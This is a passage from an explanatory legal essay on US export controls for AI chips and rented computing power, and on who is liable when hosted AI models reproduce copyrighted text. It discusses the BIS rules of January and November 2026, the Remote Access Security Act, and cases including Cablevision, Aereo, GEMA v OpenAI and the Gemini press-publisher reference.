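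Under the January 2025 rule, F must presume from the start that the dies are restricted, even without evidence against S. F can't overcome the presumption by repeating what S told it. It can package the chip itself, confirm that the finished part has one die, and attest that it has 18 billion transistors, or it can send the dies to an approved packager that will give the attestation. Otherwise F needs a licence, even if S really does make security cameras.

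If S wants two dies in each package, the count is 36 billion and no attestation will help until 2029, when the limit for parts without high-bandwidth memory reaches 40 billion. F can still apply for a licence and explain what the chip does. Officials can then assess the application before the shipment, whereas previously they might have had only a processor to take apart afterwards.

The Sophgo order would have met the same obstacle. Sophgo is based in China, so it could not have been an authorized designer. TSMC could not have relied on Sophgo's word, and sending the dies to an unapproved packager would have required a licence.

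F did not design the chip and may know less about it than anyone else involved, but it must prove that the chip is unrestricted or get permission to ship it. BIS explained that it also placed the reporting duty on foundries because only a few companies can make these chips and each deals with many designers and packagers, so reports from the foundries can cover a much larger industry.

### Doubts about whether the rule applied

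The January 2025 rule's presumption that a chip is restricted matters only if sending a restricted chip somewhere requires a licence. The worldwide licence requirement for these chips came from a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce that regulation, which weakened the January rule.

John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS in an August 2026 letter to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He argued that BIS's announcement had left it unclear whether a foundry could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without making the required checks.

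In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS would not confirm it was enforcing the worldwide requirement, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). In June, two other senators, a Republican and a Democrat, had warned BIS that subsidiaries of Chinese firms could order custom chips from foundries such as TSMC, the Miami Herald reported.

The government had announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* went further than Moolenaar and reported that the announcement was about the foundry rule itself. In April 2026, BIS extended the foundry rule's deadline for designers. This is good evidence that BIS still considered the rule to be in force, since it would otherwise have had little reason to amend it. But a foundry still couldn't tell from the extension which shipments needed a licence.

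### The narrower rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, deals mainly with data centres that rent out computing power, but also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. Restricted chips still need a licence for three groups of countries of concern, which include China and Russia, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies based or ultimately owned in the United States.

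The same rule limits how a foundry can overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If either is in a country of concern or one of the five added countries, an attestation from the foundry or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption, according to 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a Korean trade newspaper. Only a chip from an approved or authorized designer can escape the presumption.

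In the earlier example, F could package S's chip itself and measure it at 18 billion transistors, but it still couldn't overcome the presumption because S is in Singapore. S would have to become an approved designer, or F would need a licence to send the chip to Singapore. BIS doesn't let designers headquartered in China join the approved list, because they may come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

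The Korean report describes the target as Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and have foundries in South Korea or Taiwan make them. An honest attestation about each piece would not stop that scheme, since each piece would be under the limit. BIS therefore now relies on the customer's identity instead of the chip's size for these designers.

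That makes ownership more important, and front companies hide their owners. BIS expects foundries to look for direct and indirect control from China and the other embargoed countries. With the worldwide requirement gone, a front company could also set up in a country outside the listed groups. A restricted chip for a Chinese-owned company there would still need a licence, but the foundry would have to find out who owned the company. BIS can add countries to the list if designers start moving to them.

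### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for nearly all US chip revenue, objected in March 2025 that the January rule required statements nobody could properly make. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the dies, so the packager can attest only to the package it plans to make. The association proposed dropping the attestation when a foundry ships to an approved packager. That seems reasonable, because BIS has already vetted the packager, which will know if the finished part turns out differently.

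The association also complained about the cost for small orders. Foundries often put several customers' designs on one wafer so that the customers can share the cost of prototypes. Each design may yield only a few hundred dies, too few to support an AI system, but the foundry must follow the full procedure for each design. The association wanted BIS to exempt these wafers, as well as chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it thought unlikely to be used to train AI models.

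The November rule went in the opposite direction for designers in the affected countries. A chip with 5 billion transistors now faces the same presumption as one with 50 billion if its designer is in Malaysia and not approved. This part of the policy is the hardest to defend for individual chips, since most small chips are harmless. BIS's best argument is that a scheme to split up a large chip would look like an order for small ones. An exemption limited to dies that can't be joined to others might meet both concerns. The association had suggested something close to this, offering to leave small chips with high-bandwidth memory or connections between dies out of the exemption.

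Foundries and packagers also fear losing customers. According to the Korean report, small designers without approved status had been the main users of the attestation routes, and Samsung's foundry business and Korean packagers are expected to suffer. The association warned more generally that US controls were pushing buyers towards foreign suppliers. That risk is smaller for the most advanced chips, because any rival foundry that depends on American tools comes under the same rule, and greater for designers who could use an older process that the presumption doesn't cover.

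The most basic objection is that a foundry can't know how its customer will use a chip. BIS largely agrees, and the January rule doesn't require a foundry to predict the final use. The foundry must know which process it used, how large the die is, who designed it and who will package it. Anything beyond that comes under the general duty to investigate warning signs and the export rules' knowledge standard.

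The argument for putting the burden on the foundry is that only the foundry receives the layout for every order. A designer knows only its own products, a packager sees only the dies sent to it, and the government knows only what others report. But a foundry may not understand the layouts it receives, and some contracts forbid it from examining them closely. It can ask for different terms in future contracts, and a customer with a legitimate design may accept them to get its chips made.

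TSMC's later conduct suggests that foundries can find out more when they try. In 2025 it stopped working with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation raised concerns about possible breaches of US export controls. This one case doesn't show how many front companies a foundry would miss. But PowerAIR was in one of the five countries that BIS added the following year, and TSMC dropped it without waiting for the government to identify it.

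## Computing power rented to customers who could not buy the chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that wanted to use advanced chips it couldn't buy could rent time on them in a data centre outside China, instead of using a front company to order them from a foundry. It could send in its data and get back the results over the internet. Because the chips stayed outside China, the rental did not need the licence that a shipment there would have required.

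A data centre's owner keeps its machines and decides who may use them. Under the test that ATF applied to milling machines and TTB to cigarette-rolling machines, that control would make the owner the maker of whatever its customers produce. Export law led to almost the opposite result. A company needed a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese customer, but not to keep control of them and rent them out, because export law regulates where goods, software and technology go, and rented chips stay in the data centre.

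### The 2009 opinion

In October 2008 a company asked BIS how BIS rules applied to cloud computing, in which firms let customers store data or run programs on a large pool of connected computers. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the rules to the facts an applicant describes, and warned that different facts might bring different duties.

BIS concluded that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A provider that sends a customer unpublished instructions for using the service, or controlled software, does export those things, but not the computing itself.

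A foreign engineer who works out a controlled design on rented American computers and downloads it has moved technology out of the United States. A company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether that made the provider an exporter. An exporter must be in the United States, control the sending of the item, and have the authority of a "principal party in interest", which means a party that receives the "primary benefit, monetary or otherwise" of the transaction. BIS applied this last condition, the primary-benefit test, and reasoned that a user who exports his results gets the primary benefit of exporting them, so the provider was not the exporter.

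The provider earns a fee, so who gains more depends on whether one looks at the rental or at the sending of the data. BIS looked at the sending, from which the provider gains nothing extra. If ATF had used this test on the machine shops, each side could have argued that the other gained more, since the customer got a gun part and the shop got paid.

### An export with no exporter

Lawyers commonly summarise the opinion by saying that the user is the exporter. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) said that only the customer could be the exporter, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) wrote that the cloud user is generally responsible for export compliance. That summary is fair for a customer in the United States. For example, an engineer in Ohio who designs a part on rented computers and sends the drawing to Germany is the drawing's exporter.

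But the opinion dealt with a user abroad, and BIS wrote that this user "cannot be the exporter" because an exporter has to be in the United States. The provider is in the United States, but the benefit goes to the user.

BIS left one way a cloud provider might count as the exporter. A foreign party can appoint an American agent to handle an export on its behalf, and the provider could agree to act as the user's agent. Few cloud companies would have a reason to do so. Without such an arrangement there is no exporter, so nobody has the exporter's duty to find out whether the data needs a licence and, if so, to obtain one. The user may take on duties later by sending the design on to a third country, but those duties wouldn't cover its export from the United States.

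EPA can name two manufacturers of one chemical because the plant always counts and the customer sometimes does too. Under BIS's definition there may be no maker, because one person must meet both conditions and cloud computing divides them between the provider and the customer. Any law that requires a maker to meet several conditions can leave the same gap when a service splits up the work.

### What the provider could not see

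The company had told BIS that a provider had "no visibility" of the programs its customers ran. BIS's main conclusion didn't depend on this, because a provider would ship nothing even if it read every file. But the provider's ignorance affected its other duties.

One decision by the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concerned a licence exception for computers, known as APP. The exception let companies export certain computers without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud service where a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which. It also decided that providers did not have to ask customers their nationality.

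The important exception was section 744.6 of the export rules, which requires an American to get a licence before performing any service that he knows will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This applies even when the service is not itself subject to the export rules, so it covers cloud computing. BIS also reminded the company that the Treasury's sanctions apply separately.

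Section 744.6 works like secondary liability, because it holds Americans responsible for helping, regardless of who exports anything. It also has the usual weakness of secondary liability, because the government has to show knowledge. Under the export rules, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, but a provider that cannot see its customers' work and has no other reason for suspicion does not have that awareness.

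That assumption was more reasonable in 2009 than it is for AI. A company that wants a thousand AI chips for three months will probably negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill. The provider may never read the customer's code, but it knows who the company is, or could find out, and can guess what a job of that size is for. The provider of a hosted AI model knows even more, since it receives the request itself, often in plain English.

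In May, BIS (2025) updated its earlier opinions with a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It warned that a licence might be needed to supply chips to a data centre that would do such training, or to use chips already in a data centre for it. Americans might also need a licence to support such training. Companies may not "self-blind" to avoid the requirement. The law firm Hughes Hubbard saw the statement as aimed especially at operators of foreign data centres with Chinese clients.

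The warning applied only when the parties knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so a data centre that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer seemed to be outside it. But BIS added that it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training dangerous models even if the company had broken no rule.

### Foreign staff and software on a server

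BIS had extended the 2009 reasoning twice by then. In 2011 it considered cloud companies whose network administrators were foreign nationals. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, so a provider might have needed a licence for an administrator who could read customers' files. BIS decided that the provider did not need one, because it is not the exporter of what its users store, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

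Export Law Blog objected, rightly it seems, that this misses the purpose of the deemed-export rule, under which a person who gives a foreigner access counts as an exporter even if he sends nothing abroad. The blog also noted that BIS had not mentioned the customer, who had put controlled data where foreign staff could read it. BIS partly addressed this in 2016 with a rule that storing data in the cloud is not an export if the data has end-to-end encryption of a set standard and the customer does not deliberately keep it in an embargoed country. The export happens only when someone gives a foreigner the means to read the data.

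BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerned finished software that customers use over the internet without downloading it. BIS compared this with an ordinary app store, where the buyer receives a copy of the program. With the cloud software, the foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back. BIS accepted that this might export some technology, but not the software. Foreign governments could therefore use certain encryption programs on an American server that they would have needed a licence to download.

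Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of a foreign user who runs Photoshop, the image-editing program, on a distant server. He uses it exactly as he would on his own hard drive, apart from a slight lag if the connection is poor. That is a strong point if a control is meant to deny someone the use of a program, but a weaker one if it is meant to stop him from obtaining the program, because he can't copy it, take it apart or keep using it after the provider closes his account. Latham & Watkins credit the opinion with letting online software businesses grow without each customer's visit counting as a possible export. On the same reasoning, a foreigner who types a question to a hosted AI model has not received the model.

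### Renting what a company could not buy

From 2022, BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but did not change its opinions on computing services. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes how data centres in less restricted places, such as parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East, then began buying the chips and selling Chinese companies remote use of them.

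IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, estimates how much computing power renting could add. If press reports are right that Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, renting would raise China's total supply of advanced computing by about 60%. That implies a supply of about 1.1 million H100-equivalents without renting. Even a tenth of the reported amount would be a large gap in a policy meant to limit the AI models Chinese companies can train.

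Representative Bill Huizenga, a critic of these rentals, told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". A chip does the same calculations whoever owns it, and a company that trains a model on rented chips and downloads it loses little when its access to the chips ends.

Renting still differs from buying. A rented chip can't end up in a weapon. Its owner can cut the customer off, and BIS can put pressure on the owner, but neither can control a chip that has reached China. These differences matter most for work that needs computing continuously, such as running a model for millions of users, and least for a single training run.

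Lawful rentals also depend on the chips being where their owner says they are. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that sells computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. Renting out the chips was mostly lawful, but diverting them would not have been. Commerce Department agents made site visits with Singapore police in 2025. Such visits can show whether the chips are still in the racks, but not who is using them remotely.

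### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress gave BIS power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. The Remote Access Security Act would add a fourth activity, remote access. The House text, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines this as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US jurisdiction that is somewhere else, if the Commerce Secretary decides that its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

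The bill refers in several places to providing such access as well as having it, so BIS could require a licence from the cloud company and would no longer have to find an exporter. The bill would cover merely negligent access, but prosecutors in criminal cases would have to prove the same state of mind as they do now. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a licence.

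The House passed an earlier version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0. Two Republican and two Democratic senators had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Freshfields reported at the end of July that it was still awaiting a vote. In mid-November the Associated Press reported only that the House had passed the bill. If the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

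Supporters mainly argue that current law doesn't clearly cover remote use. Representative Michael Lawler, the bill's sponsor, called this a major loophole, and Representative Gabe Amo complained that President Trump had dropped the previous administration's attempt to close it and had not replaced it. Representative Michael Baumgartner feared uses including surveillance that undermines human rights, training AI models that help with weapons of mass destruction, and offensive hacking. Nobody spoke against the bill in the debate.

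The best objection to the House text is that it covers any item under US jurisdiction, so BIS could in principle require licences for foreigners to use ordinary online software. IAPS supports the legislation but warns that a version this broad risks giving the executive branch sweeping authority over such services. Latham & Watkins adds that customers could lose access to their cloud services while a licence application is pending.

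The Senate version is much narrower. It covers only infrastructure services, in which the customer rents the bare machines, and applies only to items on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of sensitive goods and technology, and to users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. IAPS proposes adding managed platforms, where the provider also supplies and runs the training software, because the same customer could train its model there. It does not propose adding finished software.

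That choice affects hosted AI models as well as chips, because the models count as finished software. IAPS describes a letter from the Commerce Secretary telling Anthropic, an American AI developer, that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the rules about military intelligence and referred to sending or taking the model out of the country. Anthropic shut off access to the models, which suggests that it read the letter as covering people who only queried them. IAPS doubts that current law goes that far, and the 2014 opinion is a good reason for doubt. If Congress gives BIS this authority, IAPS thinks the law should specify what BIS can and can't control, so that officials have less need to stretch rules written for other purposes.

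Another bill, the Cloud Security Act, does not address licences. Introduced in June by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). This would help providers that want to report a customer but fear the legal consequences, but would not affect those willing to rent to anyone who pays.

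### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its interim final rule in November 2026, before the Senate acted. The same rule narrowed the ways foundries can show that a chip is unrestricted. As an interim final rule, it took effect on November 19, before the public had commented on it, with comments due by January 19, 2027.

The new section 744.24 is an end-use control, a licence requirement triggered by what an item will be used for or by whom. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power, directly or through someone else, to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. BIS will consider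 each application case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this score roughly by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,840. About 760 H100s reach the threshold, which is fewer than a hundred of the usual eight-chip servers. Leading AI developers train their models on many times that number, so the threshold is low enough to cover a serious training project without covering a university laboratory's rental.

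An operator can't avoid the threshold simply by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents a Chinese company 500 H100s in one city and 400 in another, each site is below the limit, but together they exceed it, with a score of about 14.3 million. Whether the operator needs a licence depends on how closely it has connected the sites. The firm advises the industry to consider sending BIS comments on these provisions. It also advises operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the computing they supply to Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

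Suppose a distributor sells 2,000 H100s to an operator in Japan, a country for which the sale needs no licence. The operator plans to rent 1,000 of them, with a combined score of 15.8 million, to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. If the distributor knows of the plan when it sells the chips, it needs a licence. If the operator finds this customer only six months later, the distributor has done nothing wrong, but the operator needs a licence before it gives the customer access. The operator would need that licence even if it had bought the chips second-hand from a bankrupt rival, because the duty doesn't depend on having taken part in the original export.

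If the customer took only 700 chips, the score would be 11.1 million and nobody would need a licence. But the threshold is "aggregate", so the operator apparently has to add up what it supplies to all such customers. A contract with another Chinese-owned company for 100 chips would then put the operator over the limit.

Export rules usually exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value, but this rule has no such exemption. A server assembled in Taiwan is therefore subject to section 744.24 if it contains the covered chips, however small their share of its price.

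A data centre that was already supplying significant computing power to such companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. If it doesn't, it will "face future export restrictions". Applying by then isn't enough, so an operator's compliance depends partly on how quickly BIS processes applications. BIS did not say in its summary that operating without a licence after the deadline would itself be an offence. The threat is that the operator may not get more chips, which could matter more to a growing business than a fine.

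Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for shoppers or posts for social media users, are exempt because, according to BIS, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is large, since retailers and social media companies are among the biggest users of AI chips. But the same chips can run a recommender and later train a language model, so an operator who relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. The company told BIS in 2008 that a provider couldn't see this. An operator could ask the customer for a written promise, but that would have the same weakness as foundries' past reliance on a designer's description of its chip.

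The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in its last days. The rule would have required licences for chips worldwide and controlled the export of the weights of certain AI models. BIS never enforced it. The November rule rescinded it, and its classification for model weights has also been removed.

### A duty attached to the chips

Under the November rule, a cloud provider that rents out computing power still isn't exporting it, but exporting, reexporting or transferring chips meant for certain kinds of renting now requires a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule materially narrows the position BIS took in 2009 without entirely upending it.

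The rule covers the operator in Japan because of the word "transfer". BIS had defined an in-country transfer in its 2025 statement as a change in an item's end use or end user. A chip can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack if its owner starts using it to serve a Chinese company. This clever use of an old term resembles ATF's claim that a shop "distributes" a gun part by handing it back to the customer who brought it in.

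BIS probably wrote the rule this way because Congress has let it control items, including their uses and users, but hasn't clearly let it control services. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence when someone trains a model by remote access. A data centre charged under the new rule could quote him. BIS could answer that it is regulating chips, as it always has, and that controls on what a buyer does with an item are not new. That answer is strong when a distributor sells chips knowing that a Chinese company will use them, but weaker when an operator's chips have not changed owner or building.

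Tying the rule to the chip also lets some providers escape it. The rule covers overseas data centres, and a transfer under the export rules takes place within a foreign country. A provider that buys chips in the United States and keeps them there has neither exported nor transferred them, so it seems able to rent them to a Chinese company in any quantity without a licence under section 744.24. Section 744.6 still applies if the provider knows that the work is for weapons. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap, because the House bill defines remote access by the distance between the user and the item and doesn't require the item to be abroad.

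Because the duty attaches to the chips, it also applies to companies further up the supply chain. BIS expects both chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership from the embargoed countries or Macau. A distributor may therefore have to ask who will rent the chips from the buyer, as well as who is buying them. The Chinese customer's work is the reason for the rule, but the customer would ordinarily need no licence because it doesn't transfer the chips.

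The knowledge requirement limits this. BIS presumes that certain chips leaving a foundry are restricted unless the foundry proves otherwise. Section 744.24 has no such presumption against data centres, so a distributor that makes reasonable enquiries and is deceived has not broken it. A distributor that deliberately avoids asking probably has broken it, because officials can treat the avoidance as knowledge. Deciding how much a distributor must ask about its customers' customers is likely to be the main difficulty in practice.

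Lawyers also dispute what the rule implies about the past. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely "significant but contestable". Operators had good reason to think they were acting lawfully, since BIS had published its view of cloud computing in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. BIS may point to its statement of May 2025, but that concerned weapons and military intelligence. The dispute makes it awkward for operators to apply for a licence before the February deadline, because they have to tell BIS about customers it may think they should never have served.

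### China's draft controls on models

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, which lets other software send requests to the model. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable.

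The distinction is close to the one BIS made in 2014. A foreigner who queries a model on a server in China receives answers and not the model, so no export takes place. If the provider installs the model on a server in Frankfurt, it has exported the model. A Chinese provider therefore needs permission to sell answers to a German customer only if it keeps the model outside China.

This makes sense if the ministry mainly wants to prevent foreigners from obtaining the technology. It makes less sense as a way to prevent misuse, one of the ministry's stated aims, because a foreigner can misuse a model's answers wherever the server is. The provider can at least watch for misuse and close accounts, and Beijing could more easily require this when the server is in China.

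The American and Chinese controls could both apply to the same data centre. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to run a restricted model for customers in Southeast Asia. Under the November rule, the Malaysian operator needs an American licence because it is supplying the computing. Under the Chinese draft, the developer would need Beijing's permission because it is deploying the model abroad. The draft is not yet final, but ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

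## Text and images produced by a hosted AI model

Under BIS's reasoning about online software, a person who queries a hosted AI model receives its answers but not the model. Those answers can still break the law. A chatbot may write out a song that its provider has no licence to copy, falsely accuse a company of fraud, or generate a nude image of a real person. The provider can then argue that the user requested the output, and the user can argue that the provider's computers made it.

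The provider's best argument comes from American copyright law, and from a dispute over television recorders.

### The customer who pressed record

In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that it would keep and customers would operate from home. A customer would choose a programme by remote control, and Cablevision's system would save a copy on its own hard drives for that customer to watch at any time. Cartoon Network and other programme owners sued, and a trial judge held that Cablevision would be making the copies without permission.

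The Second Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). It applied the volitional conduct requirement, under which a direct infringer's own act must cause the copy. The requirement goes back to a 1995 case about Netcom, an internet provider whose computers automatically copied messages posted by a critic of Scientology. Copyright infringement doesn't require knowledge or fault, so without a limit like this, Netcom would have infringed whenever a stranger's unlawful message passed through its machines.

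The judges considered two acts that might have caused the copy of a television programme. Cablevision had built and maintained the system, and the customer had ordered it to record that programme. They decided that the customer's act caused the copy. They reasoned that a shop that charges people to use its photocopier does not make the copies. They distinguished this from a customer asking an employee to do the copying, because the employee chooses to operate the machine, whereas an automatic system carries out the command without making a choice.

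ATF would have decided the Cablevision case the other way, because Cablevision owned the equipment, controlled who could use it and charged for the service, as Roh did with his mill. One reason for the difference is that copyright owners could also sue a company for contributing to its customers' infringement. The plaintiffs had chosen not to, but the option meant that Cablevision was not beyond the law's reach. ATF had no such alternative, because a private person who makes a gun for himself commits no offence and so nobody can be his accomplice. The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling for Cox has since narrowed the alternative in copyright, which gives anyone who sues an AI company over its users' copies more reason to argue that the company infringed directly.

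The decision may offer the provider of a hosted model some protection, because the system answers each user's request automatically and no employee reads it. But Cablevision's recorder saved exactly the programme the customer picked, and until somebody picked one the system held no more than about a second of it. A chatbot generates the words of its answer, and it may have memorised the text years before anyone asked for it. The Second Circuit also left open whether a company could contribute enough to a copy made by somebody else to be directly liable for it.

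### Thousands of tiny aerials

Aereo, a start-up, designed its system around the decision. It installed thousands of aerials, each about the size of a dime. When a subscriber chose a broadcast, the system tuned an aerial and saved a copy for that subscriber alone, then streamed the copy a few seconds behind the live programme. Aereo paid the broadcasters nothing. It said that the subscriber performed the programme, using equipment that Aereo merely supplied.

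The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Congress had rewritten the Copyright Act in 1976 to cover cable companies that retransmitted broadcasts, and the majority thought Aereo resembled one so closely that the technical differences didn't matter. A subscriber who clicked on a programme neither knew nor cared that he had his own aerial. TTB had reasoned similarly when it considered the substance of the tobacco shops' business rather than its form.

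Justice Scalia, dissenting in *Aereo*, would have asked who chose the content. By his reasoning, a video-on-demand service performs its films because it chooses them, while a copy shop lets its customers choose what to copy. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that also gives its customers a library card.

The *Aereo* majority did not abolish the volitional conduct requirement. It accepted that a user's role in operating the equipment and choosing the content might matter in other cases, and it declined to rule on remote recorders or cloud computing. Lower courts have kept the requirement. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit asked whether a property website had controlled the copying beyond the general operation of its site, selected the material or instigated the copying. After *Aereo*, therefore, a company whose whole service is one that Congress meant to regulate cannot use the requirement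 as a defence, but most others still can.

Scalia's distinction doesn't settle whether an AI provider counts as the maker. The provider resembles the film service because it chose the texts that trained the model, but it probably chose them by the billion without looking at any one song, and it was the user who chose the song. No American appeals court appears to have decided which of them makes the copy when a chatbot writes out the lyrics, though a German court has.

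### Lyrics by nine songwriters

GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, tested ChatGPT with songs by nine of them, including Kristina Bach and Rolf Zuckowski. It sued two companies in the OpenAI group after simple queries returned large parts of the lyrics verbatim, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

OpenAI argued that its models store no songs but learn patterns from the whole body of training text and generate something new from them. It also argued that the user was responsible for the lyrics because they could not appear without a user's input, as Euronews (2025) reported.

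The Munich Regional Court rejected both in November 2025. On the first, it relied on research into memorisation, in which a model stores some of its training text verbatim and can reproduce it. The law firm Heuking (2025) explains that the judges thought the lyrics too long for the match to be a coincidence. Arithmetic supports them: even with a generous 50% chance of guessing each next word, a model that had not been trained on a song would get a hundred words right in a row about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

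On the second argument, the court gave four reasons for holding OpenAI responsible, which Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reproduces from the court's press release. OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and determined the models' architecture, and the models generated the specific content of the answers. The prompts were simple, and Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court* describes them as merely triggering processes inside the model.

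OpenAI's argument was close to the one that had succeeded for Cablevision. Some of the court's answers would also have applied to Cablevision, which had designed its system and decided how it worked. The stronger point against OpenAI is that the lyrics were already in the model. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, explains that the judges found two reproductions, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when the chatbot displayed them. A European exception for text and data mining allowed OpenAI to copy texts while assembling its training data, but not to keep the lyrics in the model. On the court's view, OpenAI had therefore infringed before any user typed anything, and only the second reproduction raised the question of whether OpenAI or the user had made the copy.

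The court granted GEMA an injunction, damages and a right to information, but dismissed a claim that the chatbot had violated the writers' personality rights by crediting them with altered lyrics. It recognised that OpenAI can't easily remove a song from a trained model, but required the company to prevent further infringements. According to Conventus Law, that might mean filtering answers, buying licences or retraining.

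OpenAI said it would appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which could refer questions to the EU Court of Justice. No appeal judgment appears to have followed by late 2026, so only a first-instance court has ruled on the case.

### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The EU Court of Justice already has a similar question before it, in a case from Hungary. In July 2023 a local news site reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. Somebody later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the answer described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water. The article had not mentioned a pool, and one with those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

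The publisher Like Company sued Google under a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications. A Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, among other things, whether the provider is the one reproducing a publication when a user's instruction refers to it and the chatbot then displays part of it (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling*, 2025).

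According to Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, Gemini almost certainly used the live web page. Nobody had to show that it had memorised the article. Retrieval-augmented generation, the technique involved, fetches documents when the user asks and gives them to the model as material for its answer. It is closer to Cablevision's recorder than to the Munich lyrics because the copying begins with the user's request.

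In an opinion delivered in November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, said that infringement depends on whether the chatbot got round a barrier such as a paywall, and on whether its answer copies the article's manner of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Anyone may repeat the facts. On that test Google would probably win the dispute over the dolphin story, because Gemini had made up much of it.

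Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for such copying if the copying is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter the copying credibly and effectively. The second condition closely follows the court's 2021 wording on YouTube, where the people uploading videos are the obvious infringers and the platform also infringes if it neglects its safeguards. So a chatbot provider whose system copies only occasionally could apparently avoid responsibility by filtering well. A provider that sells news summaries as a main feature would have more difficulty, however good its filters were. Neither condition depends on how specific the user's request was.

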